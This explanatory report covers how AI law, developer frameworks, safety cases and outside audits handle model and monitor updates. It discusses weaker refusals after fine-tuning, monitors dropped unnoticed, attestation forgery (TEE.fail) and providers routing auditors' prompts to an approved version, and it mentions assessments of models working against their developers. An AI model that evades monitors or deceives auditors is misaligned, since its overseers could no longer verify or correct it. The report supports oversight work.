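SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the National Law Review, the strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law). Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks at that point.

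Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains, so an update that stays inside the company needs no such report. Large developers must still send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

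The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to qualify. New York copied this approach, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* shows. New York's requirements may become more specific, because the final version of its act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

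The table lists "probably not" because both triggers concern the model, and a new prompt, tool or monitor leaves the weights unchanged. California defines an AI model broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system, so a lawyer could argue that major new scaffolding counts. If a developer drops a monitor it promised in its framework, that may be a material change to the framework, which a large developer has to publish with a justification within 30 days.

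According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The coding assistant's company rents its model, so it could replace every prompt, tool and monitor it owns without reporting anything under that law. The provider would have nothing to report either, since its model hadn't changed.

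### The European rules

The EU AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the same developer later does to a model as part of one life cycle. An update therefore doesn't usually count as a new model, but the developer must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks.

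Under the guidelines, another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit. But Qi and colleagues found that even a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Compute is therefore a poor guide to how a modification affects the safety layers, though it is a reasonable guide to how much capability the modification might add.

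The code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary to sign. Signatories write a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools, more computation per answer, and changes in how other systems use the model. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the assessment before releasing the change.

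A scaffolding change clearly requires a new check when it gives the model materially more power. The rules' examples don't mention replacing a monitor, but if the report's case for acceptable risk relies on a monitor catching 90% of attacks, that case no longer holds when the replacement catches 60%.

### The developers' own triggers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules. Its triggers for updating a Model Report are close to the code's. They include further post-training that materially changes capabilities, integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, except when capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is less than a month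 away, or the model is similarly safe or safer.

The first of these exceptions has a gap. An update that weakened refusals or stopped a monitor from detecting problems might not change capabilities, and OpenAI could then leave the report unchanged at its six-monthly check. OpenAI would have to notice the damage some other way and apply its general trigger. Its "light touch evaluations", which it may run when it releases an updated model, could help if they include the safety layers. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a material change.

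The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if those changes make the earlier reports inapplicable. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

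Some older frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, since replaced, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out the model's capabilities. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Time limits help because many small changes to prompts and tools eventually lead to a new test. But both companies' rules track what the model can do, so a weaker monitor wouldn't trigger a test under either.

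### Approving changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes the manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

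The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, final since December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. For software that marks possible collapsed lungs on X-rays, the description of modifications would list each planned change, such as retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. The modification protocol would specify which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update to hospitals. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer would compare the device with and without each change, weigh the benefits against the risks, and consider what happens if it makes several of the changes. If a retrained version misses its target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the FDA cleared the software only for adults, marketing it for children would normally require a new submission.

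The coding assistant's company could write a similar plan for its probe:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the activation probe |
|---|---|
| Modification | refit w and b and reset T after the company trains a new adapter on its own code |
| Protocol | use 5,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts that nobody used for fitting; release only if the probe flags 0.5% to 2% of the harmless ones and at least 80% of the harmful ones |
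| Impact | check whether the new probe misses the same sessions as the reasoning monitor, and count the extra reviews that its flags cause |
| Outside the plan | a new base model, a new tool, or a probe that reads a different layer |

Setting the acceptance criteria in advance would work well for routine, repeated changes, such as resetting thresholds, converting a model to 8 bits or refitting a probe. The team would decide once, without a deadline, what counts as good enough. An auditor could then check each release against a document written before the results were available.

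A pre-approved change plan would work badly for a new base model. The FDA expects the changes in a plan to be specific and to keep the device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and nobody can list in advance what a more capable version might do. The American laws on frontier models also lack an equivalent to FDA approval, so a developer would write the plan and judge its own compliance. The EU AI Act comes closer to the FDA's approach for high-risk systems, a separate category that includes some software for hiring and education. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the system's first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

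### How much assessment an update needs

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by The Future Society on the OECD.AI website, tries to sort updates by risk. The researchers read 143 changelogs (developers' notes on what they have changed) published by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the code of practice. By this method, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

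The 61.1% is the share of updates whose descriptions fit a risky category, and the researchers didn't measure whether any of them caused harm. Neither percentage is a whole number out of 143 (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), so the denominator was probably different, perhaps because one changelog can announce several updates. The study also relies on what developers chose to announce, so it may miss changes such as a repaired server or a quietly adjusted monitor.

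The researchers found that the updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than they had at first release. A safety assessment from the first release would therefore describe a noticeably weaker model.

The article proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms, and a simplified assessment or none for minor improvements and developer tools. It would encourage updates that improve safety. If 61% of 143 updates needed a comprehensive assessment, the five developers would have to do about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one a month each. That is already a lot of work, and some of it looks unnecessary. One of the article's examples is the release of the Gemini app for iPhones, which needn't change the model.

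The argument for reassessing everything is that nobody knows an update's effect until they test it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update looked like a routine improvement, and so did the line in Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of replies. The article compares model updates to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when an update crashed 8.5 million computers. That update was a type of configuration file that CrowdStrike shipped routinely, with fewer precautions than new code. The example therefore supports testing every update more than it supports exempting minor ones.

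But a full reassessment of every change would also slow down repairs. If a developer needed six weeks to assess a fix to a model's refusals, the weakness would stay open for that long. Teams might also respond by bundling many changes into one release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a problem.

Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 updates in a year damage a safety layer. If the developer uses descriptions of the updates to decide which need a full assessment, and selects 4 of those 5 and 30 of the other 95, it does 34 assessments instead of 100 but releases one damaging update unchecked. If every update also goes through automated tests that catch 80% of such damage, the expected number of damaging updates that get through falls from 1 to 0.2. The best arrangement therefore seems to be to run the automated tests on every update and do a full assessment if either the description suggests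 a risk or the test results are poor. Safety updates should go through the automated tests too, since a stricter refusal policy can change a probe's scores.

### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader should assume the system is unsafe unless the case is convincing.

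Most changes affect the scope first. In one example, the scope includes a monitor that reports suspected misuse to a staff member, so removing the monitor takes the system outside the case even if the model is unchanged. The scope also allows for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and for a certain amount of additional training. Once the developer uses up either allowance, it has to write a new case.

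To find out which parts of a case a smaller change affects, the team can record the component versions behind each piece of evidence. A short case for the coding assistant might contain these claims:

| Claim | What its evidence depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. The model refuses at least 98% of malware requests | weights B1, prompt 12, serving software 4 |
| 2. The probe meets both of its error rates | weights B1, prompt 12, serving software 4, probe 3 |
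| 3. The reasoning monitor flags at least 90% of tampering sessions | weights B1, prompt 12, tools 7, serving software 4, monitor 5 |
| 4. The assistant can't change the main branch without a person's approval | gateway 2, permission list 6 |
| 5. The assistant is acceptably safe to use on customers' code | claims 1 to 4 |

Let V(c) be the set of versions behind claim c, and D the set of versions now in service. Claim c has support only if

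V(c) ⊆ D, and every claim that c relies on also has support.

When prompt 13 replaces prompt 12, claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 lose their support, but claim 4 keeps its support because code enforces it. The team then repeats the three tests. If the reasoning monitor now catches only 85% of tampering sessions, the team has to repair the monitor, withdraw the prompt, or make a different argument for claim 5, rather than just put a new date on the old report.

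The method depends on correct links, which the team can take from its dependency table. Replacing the probe affects claims 2 and 5 in the case above. But if claim 5 depends on the probe and the reasoning monitor rarely missing the same session, the case needs another claim that covers this assumption and lists both versions. Without it, the team could replace the probe, pass the check for claim 2, and never discover that the two monitors now often miss the same sessions.

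Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) automates much of this. Each claim is a record with a named property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the component's file, so the record applies only to that exact file. The records form a graph, and a program blocks a release if they don't satisfy a written policy. In one example, a system that looks up documents counts as truthful only if its data has a certificate and its search finds more than 90% of the relevant documents.

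The rules for combining claims are the weakest part of Zhao's framework. When two models vote, Zhao suggests using the lower of their two robustness scores as a conservative estimate for the pair, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. If the pair is right only when both models are, and they fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. For learned components, testing the combination is safer than using a formula. Zhao demonstrates the framework with a prototype and one case study, so there is little evidence yet about how it would work at a large developer.

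A claim can also lose its support even when no version has changed. Somebody may publish a new way to get around refusals, or customers may start using the assistant for something else. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, adapts a method used for self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to claims, and the system marks a claim for review when an indicator crosses its limit. For claim 2, the indicator could be the share of live traffic that the probe flags. Claims without a good indicator could have an expiry date instead.

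Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance. Automatic upkeep could make false assurance more likely, because people may stop reading the argument that connects the claims if a program renews every claim each week. Someone who didn't write the case should therefore reread it at every major model version, even if every test has passed.

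### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it applies this to a model's whole development. It evaluates models and safeguards at three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI's frontier training environments can no longer access the live internet. Once employees start using a model internally, they can connect it to much more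 of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

A model may need a new review even if its weights haven't changed. A checkpoint that was acceptable in a sandbox needs another review when its tools and permissions are about to change. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report when a model moves from research to internal use, because no third party gets the model.

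A review between stages doesn't cover changes made within a stage. After external release, OpenAI may edit the prompt, retrain a monitor or rewrite the serving software many times, and each change could invalidate evidence that the last review relied on. Reviewers would be able to tell from the versions listed in each claim when to look again.

OpenAI has also built a way to intervene between reviews, called the "Control Room". According to ITHome, it can stop further model output for a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the software that serves the model, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own.

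### Updates behind the same name

An auditor who approves a version also needs to know whether customers are using it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. A customer whose product requested only "gpt-4" could have moved from one version to the other without changing any code.

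The paper didn't really show that GPT-4 was getting worse, though it became famous as evidence of that. Its first version tested whether the model could identify prime numbers, using only primes, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the model had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite, so it would have seemed to improve if tested on composite numbers. The share of programs that ran unmodified fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer model put formatting marks around its code. But a change like that can still break a customer's parser, and the paper established that a name alone doesn't identify a model.

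OpenAI offered dated versions even then, and customers who want stability should use them. The weights behind a dated name usually stay the same, but the serving software can change, so a dated name wouldn't have protected anyone from Anthropic's routing and token-selection bugs in 2025.

### File hashes and hardware attestation

An auditor with access to the files can check whether they have changed by comparing hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and there is no known practical method for finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor records the hashes of everything used in the test, including the weights, the tokenizer, the system prompt, the scaffolding, the probe and its threshold. If a file's hash is different a month later, the file has changed.

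Correcting a typo in a comment changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does, so a different hash doesn't show how much has changed. A matching hash shows only that the right file exists where the auditor looked. The server may have loaded a different file, and some requests may go to a server the auditor never saw.

Hardware attestation tries to connect the file to the running machine. Some processors and AI chips can measure the software they start. As each piece loads, the chip combines its hash m with the value r already in a protected register:

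r_new = H(r_old ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, and software can't set it directly. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with r, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The auditor then checks the signature and compares r with the value the approved software should produce.

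Hardware attestation proves which software started on one machine. It covers the model's weights only if that software also hashes them as it loads them. Auditors can confirm that a customer's requests reach that machine only if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside it. Someone also has to read the software's code, because the chip will sign a correct measurement of a program that skips the monitor.

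A provider with physical access to its servers may also be able to forge the result. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment on a server's memory connections to extract the keys that sign attestation statements. Attestation therefore protects well against mistakes and outside intruders, but less well against a determined provider, which is the party the auditor is checking.

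### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

An auditor with only ordinary access can compare replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats this as a statistical question about two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a reference copy and to the live service, and measures how similar the replies are. If both serve the same model, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other as much as it resembles replies from its own source. The measure is

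MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are replies from the reference, y and y′ are replies from the service, E is an average, and k is the similarity of two replies. The three researchers got good results with a simple k that counts the positions at which two replies match.

With one-word replies, k is 1 if the words match and 0 otherwise. If the reference answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%, the three averages are 0.58, 0.50 and 0.50, so MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. If the models were identical, MMD² would be zero apart from chance variation. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates MMD².

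Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning, with an average of only 10 samples per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. The replies from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

If an auditor runs such a test every day, most of the alarms may be false. Suppose the service differs from the approved version on 1 day in 100, and the test has 77.4% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test will raise a correct alarm on 0.77% of days and a false one on 4.95%, so only about 14% of alarms will be correct. If the auditor repeats the test on fresh replies and acts only when both tests raise an alarm, about 71% of those double alarms will be correct, but the pair will detect only 60% of real differences.

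Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If only a share q of requests goes to another model, MMD² shrinks by a factor of q², so the auditor needs about 1/q² times as many replies. That is 100 times as many for q = 10%, and more than 15,000 times as many for the 0.8% of requests that Anthropic's routing bug affected at first. Cai and colleagues also found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), that tests based only on text were weak against quantized models and against providers that substitute another model at random. Tests that used the probabilities of individual tokens did better, but many services don't reveal those.

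A provider could also recognise the auditor's account or prompts and send only those requests to the approved version. The auditor can reduce this risk by testing through ordinary customers' accounts with prompts like the ones customers send. A proprietary model has no public reference copy, so the auditor has to collect reference replies during the original evaluation and keep the prompts secret.

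Monitors rarely intervene on ordinary prompts, so even a perfect match on those prompts is almost no evidence that the monitors are unchanged. To test the monitors, the auditor needs borderline prompts. If the old monitor blocked 10% of these and its replacement blocks 30%, sending about 60 prompts to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This works only for monitors that visibly block something. A monitor that only sends alerts to a security team could be removed without changing any replies.

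### What outside auditors cannot see

An auditor who only sends prompts measures the safety layers together. Say that model A's trained refusals stop 90% of malware requests and the probe stops 80% of the rest, so 2% get through. If model B refuses 98% and the probe has stopped working completely, 2% still get through. The two systems look the same from outside, but the second has lost its backup, and the next jailbreak that defeats the refusals will meet no resistance. Each kind of missing access leaves particular questions open:

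| Without access to | The auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|
| Weights | whether the files in service are the ones in the test, or whether the operator has merged an adapter into them |
| Activations | the probe's error rates on the current model, or how close harmful prompts come to the threshold |
| Monitor logs | what share of traffic the monitor received, when its threshold last moved, or how many alerts nobody answered |

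OpenAI has begun to give some outsiders more access than this. On 16 November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work inside the company. Assessors get the access their work needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

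thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged the model to work against its developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. The last question overlaps with the monitorability tests, and nobody can answer the third without internal records.

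The public will still see only part of what the assessors find. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how a redaction or a refusal to confirm a statement limits its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

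The assessors also see only "selected" models and checkpoints, so each finding is about particular versions. OpenAI may train, release and replace several versions during a four-month assessment. If the published reports include the hashes of the checkpoints and the versions of the monitors that the assessors examined, a later auditor with access to the files can check whether the findings apply to the system in use at that time.
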